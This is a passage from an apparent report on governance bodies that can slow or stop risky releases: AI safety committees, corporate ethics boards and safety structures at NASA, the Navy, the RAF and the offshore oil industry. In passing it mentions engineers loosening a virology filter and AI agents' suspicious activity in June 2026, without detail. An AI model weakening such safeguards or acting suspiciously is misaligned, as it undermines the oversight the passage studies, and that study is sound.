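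The lack of staff is the most telling point, because the nonprofit could fix it. The memorandum requires the corporation to supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. If the foundation's directors asked for ten analysts, the corporation would have to provide them. If they haven't asked, the most likely explanation is that most of them also direct the corporation and don't feel the need. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

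Sceptics also cite November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which had full legal authority, dismissed the chief executive but then had to reinstate him. The episode shows that the board needed the consent of employees and investors, who could take the company's value elsewhere, at least as much as that of management. It is an imperfect guide to a dispute over a model, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than worries about safety, led to the firing. The directors had also given staff little explanation. Employees who would leave over the loss of their chief executive might accept a month's delay to a launch, especially if the committee told them why.

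On present evidence, these bodies can slow a release when management is willing to listen, but we don't know whether they can stop one when it isn't. One well-documented disagreement would teach us more than many more reviews without one. If OpenAI disclosed, for example, that Altman had wanted to release a model on a certain date, that the committee had refused, and that the model came out six weeks later with a particular safeguard added, that would answer most of the sceptics' case.

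### A committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. They examined the unusual corporate structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which they regard as full of conflicts of interest, and asked whether companies that write a public mission into their structure may neglect ordinary good governance.

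A legal duty to have a safety committee would have clear advantages. Each developer's structure now reflects its own history, and outsiders need weeks to understand who can do what. A common rule would make these structures easier to follow and compare. It would also prevent a company from quietly dissolving its committee after a disagreement, and would cover developers that never had a nonprofit for an attorney general to supervise. Directors may also find it easier to support a legally required committee against an impatient chief executive, since they can't be accused of creating the obstacle.

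The word "startups" would need some care, because Google and Meta build frontier models but aren't startups, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. A rule based on how powerful the models are would cover all three.

Legislators could also easily write a law that only produces more committees. If it required a committee of three directors with "AI safety" in its title, every developer could comply within a month, and most would probably appoint people they already had. Legislators would do better to start with the less prominent terms of OpenAI's memorandum: a chair who does not sit on the commercial board but sees its papers, the authority to halt a release even when the thresholds permit it, and staff whom management must supply on request. They should then add two duties the memorandum lacks, to tell the committee promptly about failures during testing and to publish,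 perhaps a year later, what the committee asked for and what the company did.

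## Research ethics review brought into technology companies

American law has required review committees in medical research since the 1970s. These committees, called institutional review boards, must approve a study on people before researchers can carry it out. In the 2010s several technology companies set up ethics bodies, some inspired by these boards. Most of the company bodies gave expert advice but had no power to refuse a project.

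### How an institutional review board works

In the early 1970s Americans learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men for decades without treating them. *Completing a first-rate review*, from the University of Nevada, Reno, recounts that Congress created a commission to develop principles for research. Research ethics boards are meant to protect the rights and welfare of research participants.

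Suppose a psychologist wants to try a new therapy for insomnia on volunteers. Before she enrols anyone, she must send her university's ethics board her plan, including how she will choose participants, what she will tell them about the risks and how she will keep their records private. The board can approve the plan, demand changes or reject it. If the board rejects it, the university's leaders can't approve the study.

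The Common Rule, which covers most research the American government funds, requires a review board to have at least five members. At least one must have no other tie to the institution, at least one must come from outside the sciences, and nobody may help review their own study. Most members are still colleagues of the researchers, so the board's independence comes largely from the law. A university that ignored its board could lose federal funding.

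Review continues after approval. Researchers on multi-year projects typically report to the board annually and get its approval before they change the plan, according to *Research Ethics From the Inside* (Ross, 2019). Under such a rule, the engineers in the first chapter's example would have needed the board's approval before they loosened the virology filter.

A legal requirement for ethics review doesn't guarantee that anybody follows it. In the early 1990s, Ross was an officer of a consulting firm that mostly ran health surveys for federal agencies. The firm assumed the Common Rule wouldn't require it to set up ethics approval. Its federal clients didn't mention the matter for three years, and Ross and the other managers took their silence as confirmation.

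There is also no agreed way to tell whether a board protects people. A workshop agenda published by HHS, the American health department, lists talks on measuring boards' effectiveness through compliance checks, accreditation and peer review. Compliance checks mainly show whether researchers follow the approved plan, which might be a poor plan. So the companies were copying a structure that had legal power and long experience but no agreed measure of its effect.

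### Facebook's research review

The law did not require ethics review for most company research. In *Disrupting IRB*, a talk about Microsoft's research division, Tsai (2015) pointed out that industry laboratories don't face the same requirements as universities and may have no ethics review. Microsoft Research built its own review system, customised for people who study the web.

Facebook's research review became public after a scandal. In 2014 researchers reported that the company had altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to test whether seeing more cheerful or gloomier posts changed the mood of the users' own posts. Nobody had asked the users for specific consent. Some of the researchers had ties to Cornell University, but Cornell's ethics board didn't review the experiment because Facebook had run it for its own purposes.

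Jackman and Kanerva (2016), two Facebook employees, later described in *Evolving the IRB* how the company reviews such research. The review covers research that helps a company decide what products to build and which features to change. They argue that existing ethical guidelines don't always address the problems industry researchers face, and that each company should develop practices that suit its own environment while taking account of the values in law and ethics.

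The case for adapting the medical model is reasonable. A product team may run hundreds of small experiments on things like the colour of a button, and spending a month reviewing each one would protect nobody. But the parts of the model that fit a company worst, such as a refusal that managers can't overrule, also constrain it most. No law like the Common Rule backed Facebook's reviewers, so any power they had to refuse a study came from Facebook, which could take it back.

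The paper made an internal procedure available for other companies to copy. The Future of Privacy Forum welcomed it in *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process* and brought corporate and academic leaders together to discuss it, as described in *Examining Ethics, Privacy, and Research Reviews*. The paper was two employees' description of their own employer's process, which is good evidence of how the process was set up. To judge whether it worked, the leaders would have needed to know how many studies the reviewers had changed or refused, and preferably what happened to a study that a senior manager badly wanted.

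### DeepMind's ethics board and health reviewers

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, press reports said that DeepMind's founders had been promised an ethics board as part of the sale. The companies didn't announce who sat on it, and for years outsiders couldn't tell what powers it had or what it did. No publicly known decision tested the board, so it isn't evidence for or against such boards.

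DeepMind was far more open about its health division, which it founded in 2016. It asked nine well-known people to be independent reviewers, chaired by Julian Huppert of Jesus College, Cambridge. They could look at anything except confidential patient data, spend a budget on their own investigations, and tell the press what they found, as Huppert recounts in *A New model for oversight of technology companies*. They signed no confidentiality agreements, and their only real obligation was to publish an annual report, with no say from DeepMind in its contents. They could not stop a project.

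The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel was tested by a dispute over patient records at the Royal Free, a London hospital whose staff used DeepMind's Streams app to spot acute kidney injury. Critics complained that DeepMind had more control over the hospital's data than the law allowed. The panel commissioned a legal opinion at DeepMind's expense, which concluded that the company had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf. According to the panel (2018), Britain's data protection regulator agreed about DeepMind's role in July 2017 but ruled that the hospital had broken the law when it supplied patient details for testing the app. A review body that examines only the company can correctly clear it even when patients didn't get the protection they were due.

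The panel did change some of DeepMind's practices. It recommended that DeepMind publish its future contracts with public bodies, and the company soon posted contracts with two more hospitals on its website. After the panel criticised the lack of public engagement, DeepMind set up a group of patients and carers and held a series of events with them. The panel also hired a security firm to examine the app and its data centre, and published the firm's findings, including the flaws it found.

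The panel's follow-up was a little generous. In its 2018 report, the panel wrote that DeepMind "has now dealt with" the security findings, but the company's reply in the same report lists most of the further fixes as planned. This probably did no harm, because the flaws were minor and DeepMind's design had already reduced the risk, but a stricter panel would have waited until the fixes were finished.

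The reviewers made less progress on DeepMind's links with Google. In 2017 they noted that the company didn't explain the relationship properly to the public, and a year later they found the gap just as conspicuous. Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018) reports that they also wanted to know how the company would make money. Huppert gives one reason they struggled. They had signed no confidentiality agreements, so DeepMind couldn't tell them about matters at Alphabet, Google's parent company, that required one. This left them free to speak, but without access to the part of the company where the most important decisions were probably made.

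The panel lost some independence in 2018. It agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, which is reasonable because the company might spot a factual error. It also agreed to let a DeepMind executive have the final say on new reviewers, which is harder to defend.

After two and a half years, a reorganisation dissolved DeepMind Health, and the panel ended with it. The research returned to DeepMind and the products went to Google Health. These two groups could have copied the panel most easily, but Huppert writes that neither has used an equivalent approach. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, had urged other companies to follow DeepMind's example.

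### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to consider hard questions under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) promised four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) describes the council as an independent body that would review the company's projects and plans, but Google's announcement gave the council no power to block them.

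The council's members included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter calling for her removal over her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. The economist Alessandro Acquisti left the council. Another member ran a drone company, and her appointment revived worries about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019). Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, with an editor's note at the top of the original blog post.

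This episode provides almost no evidence about whether advice works, because the council hardly had time to give any. It does show how easily a company can abolish a body when it picks every member itself and nothing else supports the body. If a university abolished its institutional review board because people objected to one member, it would have to stop most of its federally funded research on people. Google lost nothing comparable. The employees who protested had no formal role in overseeing AI, yet they changed a company decision within days.

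### Axon's ethics board

Axon's board is a better test because it lasted for years and reviewed real products. Its mandate was to advise on the ethics of AI in policing technology. It had no veto, but its operating principles required Axon to consult it, according to its chair, Barry Friedman, in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

By 2022 the board had spent more than a year on a proposal for drones that carry Tasers, the electric-shock weapons Axon makes. That spring it voted 8–4 against even a small trial, in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The vote implies twelve members, although Schuett and colleagues count eleven. The split suggests the question was hard, since such a drone might sometimes save a life. The board also set out the controls it wanted if Axon went ahead anyway, and began work on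 a public report.

On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan, in which AI surveillance would activate armed drones stationed in schools and other public places. Friedman had begged him to consult the board first. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith told reporters that the idea could save lives and belonged in the public debate about school safety. Nine board members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project.

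The pause didn't last. In April 2023 Axon wrote that it saw opportunities to explore robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. A spokesman told The Markup that the Taser drone was at an early stage and that Axon had nothing for sale.

Axon had meanwhile set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". An Axon executive vice president leads the council, which the company calls independent. The Markup found no public reports or operating principles for the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. The new council looks like ceremonial adoption, though a council that worked well in private might look much the same.

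### Ethics committees in Chinese law

None of these companies had to create an ethics body or obey one, but Chinese law requires some organisations to do both. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) took effect on 1 December 2023. They require an organisation to set up an ethics committee if it works in a field such as AI, medicine or the life sciences and does research in ethically sensitive areas. Other organisations may set one up if they need it.

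A committee needs at least seven members, including experts in the technology, people with backgrounds in ethics or law, and some members from other organisations. At least five must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must support a decision. The committee can approve a project, demand changes or refuse it, and can later suspend or end a project it approved. The organisation must register its committee with the government and report on its work every year. Anyone who starts a project without the required approval, or obstructs a review, risks a penalty.

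In April 2026, ten Chinese government departments issued further measures for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) gives an unofficial translation. An organisation without a suitable ethics committee can send its project to an outside service centre for review. Three kinds of work need a second review by a panel of experts that the authorities assemble: systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect behaviour or health, models that can sway public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems for dangerous situations. Members of the original committee can't sit on this panel.

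The table compares the three outside panels with the committees that the two countries' laws require.

| Body | Reviews before work starts | Legal duty | Outside members | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American institutional review board | Yes | Yes, mainly for federally funded research | At least one | Yes |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | No, they chose what to examine | No | Yes | No |
| Google's council | Unspecified | No | Yes | No |
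| Axon's board | Axon had agreed to consult it | No | Yes | No |
| Chinese ethics committee | Yes | Yes, for sensitive AI research | Some | Yes |

China has copied much more of the medical model than the companies did. Under its rules, Axon's 8–4 vote would have stopped the trial, since only a third of the members were in favour. Smith could still have announced the idea, but he couldn't lawfully have started the work while the refusal stood. A company might choose more agreeable members next time, because the 2023 measures don't say who appoints them.

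The rules make a large exception where another regulatory process, such as the filing that China requires for generative AI services, already includes ethical requirements. In those cases, the second expert review may be unnecessary. This avoids duplicate work, but many widely used models could go without the strictest check, and the filing may not cover the same dangers. The committees also apply the state's idea of harm. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the 2025 draft, describes their task as confirming that a technology doesn't endanger lives "or undermine the Communist Party-led social order", and a committee could do the second part thoroughly without making anyone safer.

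Chinese committee members also have less freedom to speak than Huppert's panel had. They must keep technical secrets and other undisclosed information confidential. A member who is outvoted can complain to the authorities but can't disclose the company's plans to a newspaper.

There is little evidence of how the committees behave. Xia, Wang and Ge (2026), in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, surveyed 313 Chinese organisations about science ethics. They found some progress, but also incomplete rules, ethics review that wasn't very effective and weak monitoring of changing risks. Companies had the most urgent need to improve. The survey suggests that two years of legal duty hadn't been enough to make review effective, but it can't show how well the new system works because it appeared before the 2026 measures and didn't concern AI alone.

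The AI rules are still at the trial stage. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the government began a pilot in May in regions that already host national AI pilot zones. According to GMT8 Press, the pilot's tasks include developing standards for assessing ethical risks and for establishing committees. Many committees had therefore been set up, or should have been, before those standards were settled.

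I think a legal duty clearly improves a review body's formal powers, because none of the companies in the four case histories gave outsiders a power to refuse, and China's law requires one. It is still unclear whether a legal duty changes what companies do. The most useful evidence would be a few published refusals with some sign that the companies obeyed them, especially if one of the companies was large and politically well connected.

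### Influence without stop authority

Defenders of advisory boards can reply that a board doesn't need a veto to change a decision. Axon agreed not to put facial recognition on its body cameras after its board advised against it. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media. The signatories had just lost faith in Axon and had good reason to criticize it, so their evidence that it used to listen to the board is fairly strong.

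Advice can even have advantages over a veto. DeepMind might never have given nine outsiders such free access if they could also have halted its products. An advisory board can also comment on ideas early, when plans are easy to change, while a body with a veto may see only a finished proposal that its sponsors are ready to defend.

But the same Axon board couldn't prevent the announcement once the chief executive had made up his mind, even though it could give advice, had been promised consultation and could credibly threaten to resign. The resignations may have helped to win a pause, but members can resign only once, and the company chose their successors. I think advice is useful for the many decisions on which management is undecided. When management is committed and the danger is serious, as happens in a few cases, someone other than management needs the authority to stop the decision.

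Axon could have strengthened its board without giving it a veto by signing a contract to publish the board's written opinion alongside any announcement of a new weapon. Smith could still have gone ahead, but every school that read about the drones would also have read that the board opposed even a small trial.

### Which cases reach the public

These case histories are a poor sample of ethics boards, because boards that quarrel in public are more likely to make the news. Suppose an industry has 40 boards, of which 10 break down. If the press covers eight of the breakdowns and only three of the 30 boards that carry on, 73% of the published cases will be failures, although only 25% of the boards failed. Schuett and colleagues also mention bodies that were still operating when they wrote. Among them are Microsoft's Aether committee, which advises the company's leaders on AI, and an internal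 review committee at DeepMind, which played "a key role" in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Both have attracted far less attention than Google's council, which lasted nine days.

The bias can also make boards look better than they are, because a board that does nothing, with members who don't mind, is even less likely to make the news than one that works. Nine people resigned from Axon's board because they had studied the drone proposal and cared about the answer, so that board may well have been better than average. The published failures are therefore better evidence of how active boards lose arguments than of how many boards never argue at all.

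Most of the recorded successes were reported by people who sat on the boards, which is a different weakness in the evidence. Huppert, for example, was judging his own panel's work, although he was frank about its failings and called the results "a mixed bag".

With a complete list of boards, researchers could draw a sample that included boards that get little publicity. China's registration system should already hold such a list, along with an annual report on each committee's work. If the science ministry gave them access to a random hundred of those reports and let them interview the committees, researchers could count the refusals and check whether the rejected projects stopped.

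## Case histories from spaceflight, military aviation and offshore oil

A fatal accident is one of the few occasions when outsiders learn in detail how a safety structure worked, because investigators can read the minutes, emails and test results that an organisation normally keeps to itself. NASA, Britain's Royal Air Force and the offshore oil industry each copied a structure that had a good reputation elsewhere. NASA and the oil industry did so in response to a disaster, but the RAF had already copied its structure when its disaster happened.

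### How the US Navy keeps submarines safe

In April 1963 the American nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive, and all 129 people aboard died. Two months later the US Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. It aims only to keep seawater out of the submarine and to make sure the crew can get back to the surface if some comes in. Reactors and weapons have their own safety programmes.

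SUBSAFE divides the work among three offices. A programme manager must deliver the submarine on schedule and within budget. A separate engineering office, the technical authority, writes the safety requirements and decides on exceptions. A third office checks that everyone has met the requirements. Programme managers can't relax the requirements themselves to save time or money, according to an interim report on the Navy's methods (NASA, 2002).

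Suppose a shipyard is about to return a submarine to service when someone notices that a seawater valve has no record of a pressure test. The programme manager wants to sail now and test the valve later, but he has to ask the technical authority for an exception. Its engineers might refuse, or they might let the submarine sail if it stays in shallow water until the yard tests the valve. They aren't responsible for meeting his deadline, so they have little reason to accept the risk of an untested valve.

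The checking office requires "objective quality evidence", meaning a record of an observation, measurement or test that someone else can verify, and doesn't accept a signature as proof. In a vertical audit, the auditors pick a critical part and find out who installed it, whether that person had the right training, what the tests showed and where the metal came from. They examine at least three such parts after major maintenance, and the yard must correct certain faults before the crew can rehearse at the dock. According to NASA's team, a submarine cannot operate without certification.

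The Navy also tries to make its staff care about safety. In annual training, they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and are reminded that people were dying as it happened. Many designers and senior managers go to sea on a submarine's first trials, so their own safety depends on whether the valves hold.

All this took decades to develop. The Navy published the programme's main manual in 1974 and created the separate checking office in 1985, 22 years after the *Thresher* sank. Even the original programme needed repair. A senior group reviewed it from 1986 to 1988 because incidents in shipyards suggested that people were losing their focus on safety.

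### The safety office NASA already had

NASA began its study of the Navy in August 2002. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam insulation had hit the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recounts that engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it.

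After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA set up an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA opened one within months. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that the head of the office had never received that authority, and that safety staff at NASA's field centres still depended for money on the programmes they were supposed to check. Government auditors had criticised this funding arrangement in 1990.

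By then the shuttle programme could decide how much safety oversight to buy. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles for headquarters, the centre and the programme, so he had to independently assess his own work. The programme's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. NASA officials still told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. During Columbia's last flight, the safety staff at the relevant meetings hardly spoke.

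This is close to what Meyer and Rowan predicted. NASA had set up the office that a respected commission told it to create, but had not given it the money and authority it needed to do its job.

### What the accident board recommended

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with SUBSAFE, with Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, and with the Aerospace Corporation, which checks US Air Force rockets before launch. It concluded that people responsible for cost and schedule shouldn't also control the safety requirements. Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

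The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to grant waivers from them. The authority would verify that each shuttle was ready to launch and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

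The power to decide what counts as an anomaly might have mattered most to Columbia's crew, because a review body can't act on a warning that somebody else has already classified as routine. Managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue. When foam broke off and hit a booster rocket two flights before Columbia's last, the next launch went ahead on a weak rationale, and the reviewers who cleared Columbia didn't discuss the strike. OpenAI's responders made a similar judgement about their agents' suspicious activity in June 2026.

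The evidence for the board's three models was suggestive but not conclusive. Rockets that the Aerospace Corporation had helped to verify failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial launches. But the rockets and budgets may have differed too, so we can't credit the checking with the whole gap. Naval Reactors had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, but it had refined a long series of related designs, while the shuttle was a single, unusual vehicle.

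The two Navy programmes also suggest different lessons. SUBSAFE has an office that checks other people's work. According to a second benchmarking report by NASA (2003), Naval Reactors holds both programme and safety responsibility, and has made safety so much a part of everyone's job that it doesn't need a separate safety office. Both the programme manager and the relevant technical managers must agree to its important decisions. Someone copying "the Navy" could therefore reasonably either create a safety office or do without one, although engineers in both programmes can refuse to agree.

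Eight months before the board made its recommendation, the NASA team that had studied the Navy most closely wrote that centralising technical authority, the main feature of the Navy's approach, "may not be practical" for the agency. At NASA, each programme manager set technical requirements, and several headquarters offices and field centres controlled engineering standards. The team suggested a separately funded checking office instead. Such an office would have been easier to set up, but the programmes would still have written the requirements it checked.

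### What NASA set up in 2005 and soon changed

By 2005 NASA had an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese. He gave named experts, called warrant holders, authority over technical standards in their fields. They could rule on a waiver without the programme manager's consent. The formal arrangement was close to what the board had wanted.

The new technical authority had a difficult first year. SpaceNews reported that Sharon Thomas, who worked on the space station programme, told managers at a NASA conference that there was "no buy-in at the grassroots level". In August 2005, NASA's inspector general published *Risks Associated with NASA's Plan for Technical Authority*. *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005) reported that same month that seven of the 26 members of a panel that assessed NASA's return to flight blamed poor leadership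 for persistent cultural problems. Their comments suggest that the authority was starting work in the same culture that had produced the old safety office, but they don't show that it was failing, because the panelists were criticising shuttle management in general.

In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues analysed the authority's own risks by simulating how NASA's culture and structure might interact over time. They used system dynamics, a method that follows feedback loops. For example, several safe flights make managers more confident, so they move good engineers from safety analysis to urgent production work. The analysis gets worse, but nobody notices because the flights are still safe, and managers become even more confident.

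In some of the simulations, the authority established itself and kept risk low for a long time. In others it did well at first, then lost resources and credibility as people came to regard safety as a solved problem. These results depend on the simulations' assumptions, and nobody had years of data on the real authority to test those assumptions. The results are still a useful warning for anyone judging a copied review body, because the authorities that later declined looked like the lasting ones in their early years.

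The real authority didn't last long enough to test the prediction. Michael Griffin, who became head of NASA in April 2005, wanted technical authority to run through the engineering departments of the field centres, and in 2006 NASA dropped the separate network of warrant holders. There was a good argument for this, since the departments had most of the engineers and knew the hardware, while a parallel chain of experts could leave people unsure who was responsible for a technical decision. The redesign also resembled a suggestion in NASA's second benchmarking report to strengthen the agency's existing engineering organisations. But the centres depended on the large programmes for much of their work, so an engineering director who blocked a programme might hurt his own centre.

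A launch decision in June 2006 tested the arrangement. Scolese and NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of its fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. They accepted his decision, partly because a damaged shuttle's crew could take refuge in the space station, and Discovery flew safely in July.

This was a great improvement on Columbia. The objection reached the head of the agency before launch, he had to answer it, and the public knew about it. But the chief engineer and the head of safety together couldn't stop the launch. Griffin was responsible for cost and schedule as well as safety, and the board had wanted to keep the people who verified readiness apart from cost and schedule concerns. The safe flight doesn't prove that he was right, any more than Columbia's earlier safe flights proved that the foam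 was harmless.

### The safety case for the Nimrod

The RAF borrowed the safety case, a document that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under older forms of regulation, an inspector checked whether a company had met a list of requirements, so the company could pass while missing a danger that wasn't on the list. With a safety case, the operator must look for the dangers and explain why the precautions are good enough. Britain has required one for every offshore oil platform since the early 1990s, after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator can't run the platform until the regulator accepts the case.

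An aircraft's safety case might include the argument that a fuel leak won't start a fire, based on the claims that the pipes rarely leak, that any leaked fuel will drain away, and that the fuel can't reach anything hot enough to ignite it. Each claim would need evidence, such as leak records and a physical inspection of the compartments the pipes run through. If the last claim is false, the other two have to be very reliable.

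It was false for the Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that the RAF had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed or leaked onto a duct that carried very hot air and wasn't fully insulated. The danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades, and later modifications had made it worse.

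The RAF's safety case for the Nimrod should have revealed this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it between 2001 and 2005 for a Ministry of Defence project team, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review of the accident, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish".

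He mainly criticised the execution. Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left many hazards unresolved and didn't make this clear to the ministry when it handed over the work. The ministry's team didn't examine the work properly, and QinetiQ supported the safety case's approval without doing the checks an independent adviser should do. Each of the three organisations could be reassured by the involvement of the other two.

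Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have found the danger and probably prevented the accident, so he didn't recommend abandoning the method. But he thought safety cases had generally become too long and bureaucratic, and that organisations too often paid outside contractors to write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases", to remind authors to look for danger, and keeping them short, readable and close to the people who operate the equipment. He also saw strong parallels with Columbia, including the belief that past success was evidence of safety.

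Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who helped to analyse NASA's technical authority, has gone further in criticising the method. She warns that someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. A better process would have somebody try to show that the system is unsafe. Defenders can reply that a good reviewer does this, and that a written argument gives her something definite to attack. Both points seem right, so the value of a safety case depends on the person who tries to refute it. On the Nimrod, nobody with the knowledge and authority to reject the case seriously tried to find fault with it.

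An AI developer writing a safety case could easily repeat the mistake, for instance by arguing that a new model is safe because earlier ones did no serious harm. That argument would sound reasonable, but it would be weaker the more the new model differed from the earlier ones.

### How nuclear plants inspect each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the model many people have in mind when they propose that an industry police itself. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Every company operating a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States is a member.

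An INPO team visits each plant about every two years and stays for roughly two weeks. It includes experienced people on loan from other plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to fool. They watch operators at work, follow maintenance crews and put control-room staff through simulated emergencies. The team then tells the plant's managers and the company's chief executive what it found, and INPO gives the plant a rating. The company must submit a plan to fix the problems, which the next team checks. INPO keeps the reports confidential, which makes staff more willing to talk openly but means the public can't tell how its local plant did.

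INPO can't shut a plant, so it relies on others to give its findings force. When the chief executives meet each year, they hear how one another's plants have performed. An executive with a poor rating has to face peers whose businesses he is endangering, because a meltdown at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, backs up both of these pressures with its power to close a plant.

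The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator is necessary. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner didn't do enough. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and senior executives left. Peer pressure had much more effect once the plant was losing money every day.

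INPO also misses things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had been developing for years, and neither INPO nor the regulator had caught it.

### The Center for Offshore Safety

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. In January 2011 the national commission that investigated the disaster recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute based on INPO, alongside stronger government regulation. It wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, because the API lobbied for oil companies and had opposed stricter rules.

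Two months later the API announced the Center for Offshore Safety, which would be part of the API. The centre helps companies improve their safety management systems, collects information about incidents and spreads lessons from them. It also accredits firms that audit those systems. This gives it a role in regulation, because government rules now require offshore operators in federal waters to have such a system and to get it audited by an accredited outside firm.

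But the industry left out much of what makes INPO effective. Companies don't have to join the centre in order to drill. It doesn't send teams to inspect and rate every operator, so chief executives can't see a list of each other's ratings and an insurer can't use them to set premiums. An audit can show whether a company follows its own safety management system, but the system might still be wrong for a particular well.

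Some of the omissions are understandable. Nuclear plants use similar technology, and for most of INPO's early history their owners sold electricity in separate areas. Oil companies compete for drilling rights and guard their methods, so a rival's engineers are less welcome on a rig. Oil companies may also feel less exposed to one another's accidents, though they have had less reason to since 2010, when the government stopped deepwater drilling in the Gulf for months and careful operators lost business along with BP.

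None of this explains why the centre had to be part of a lobbying organisation. In 2016, more than five years after the disaster, a National Academies committee that studied the offshore industry's safety culture was still calling for an independent safety organisation of the kind the commission had proposed. The centre was useful, but it was not the independent body the commission considered essential.

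### The three copies compared

The table compares the copies on the six requirements for a review body.

| Requirement | NASA's technical authority | The Nimrod safety case | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Set standards and rule on waivers. | Show that the aircraft was acceptably safe. | Improve safety management and share lessons. |
| Access to information | Good after 2006, when it belonged to the centres' engineering departments. | The authors relied heavily on documents and too little on crews and inspections. | Depends largely on what companies and their auditors provide. |
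| Expertise | Senior engineers in each field. | The companies had experts but used them poorly. | Mostly from the industry. |
| Independence | Separate from programmes at first, then closer to them. | The ministry's team chose and paid both companies. | Part of a trade association. |
| Stop authority | It could refuse waivers, but the head of NASA could overrule it on a launch. | The ministry could have rejected the case or grounded the aircraft. | None of its own. Regulators can halt work. |
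| Follow-up | Objections went to the head of the agency. | Hazards stayed open after the ministry approved the work. | Companies repeat their audits, and the regulator receives the results. |

In all three cases, titles, documents and procedures were copied successfully. The things left out were usually outside the structure being copied. INPO's inspection standards matter more because an insurer and a regulator take an interest in the results. A safety case for an oil platform goes to a regulator who can reject it, while the Nimrod's went to a project team that wanted to finish the job. The Navy's technical authority works alongside a checking office and draws on decades of shared experience.

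This is a warning for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been planning a shared standards body. They could copy INPO's visits, rating scale and confidential reports within a year. But companies would take the ratings much more seriously if insurers charged a badly rated company more, or if a regulator could stop a company that ignored them. The three companies plan to do without government oversight, which was the part of the system that Peach Bottom's owner found hardest to ignore.

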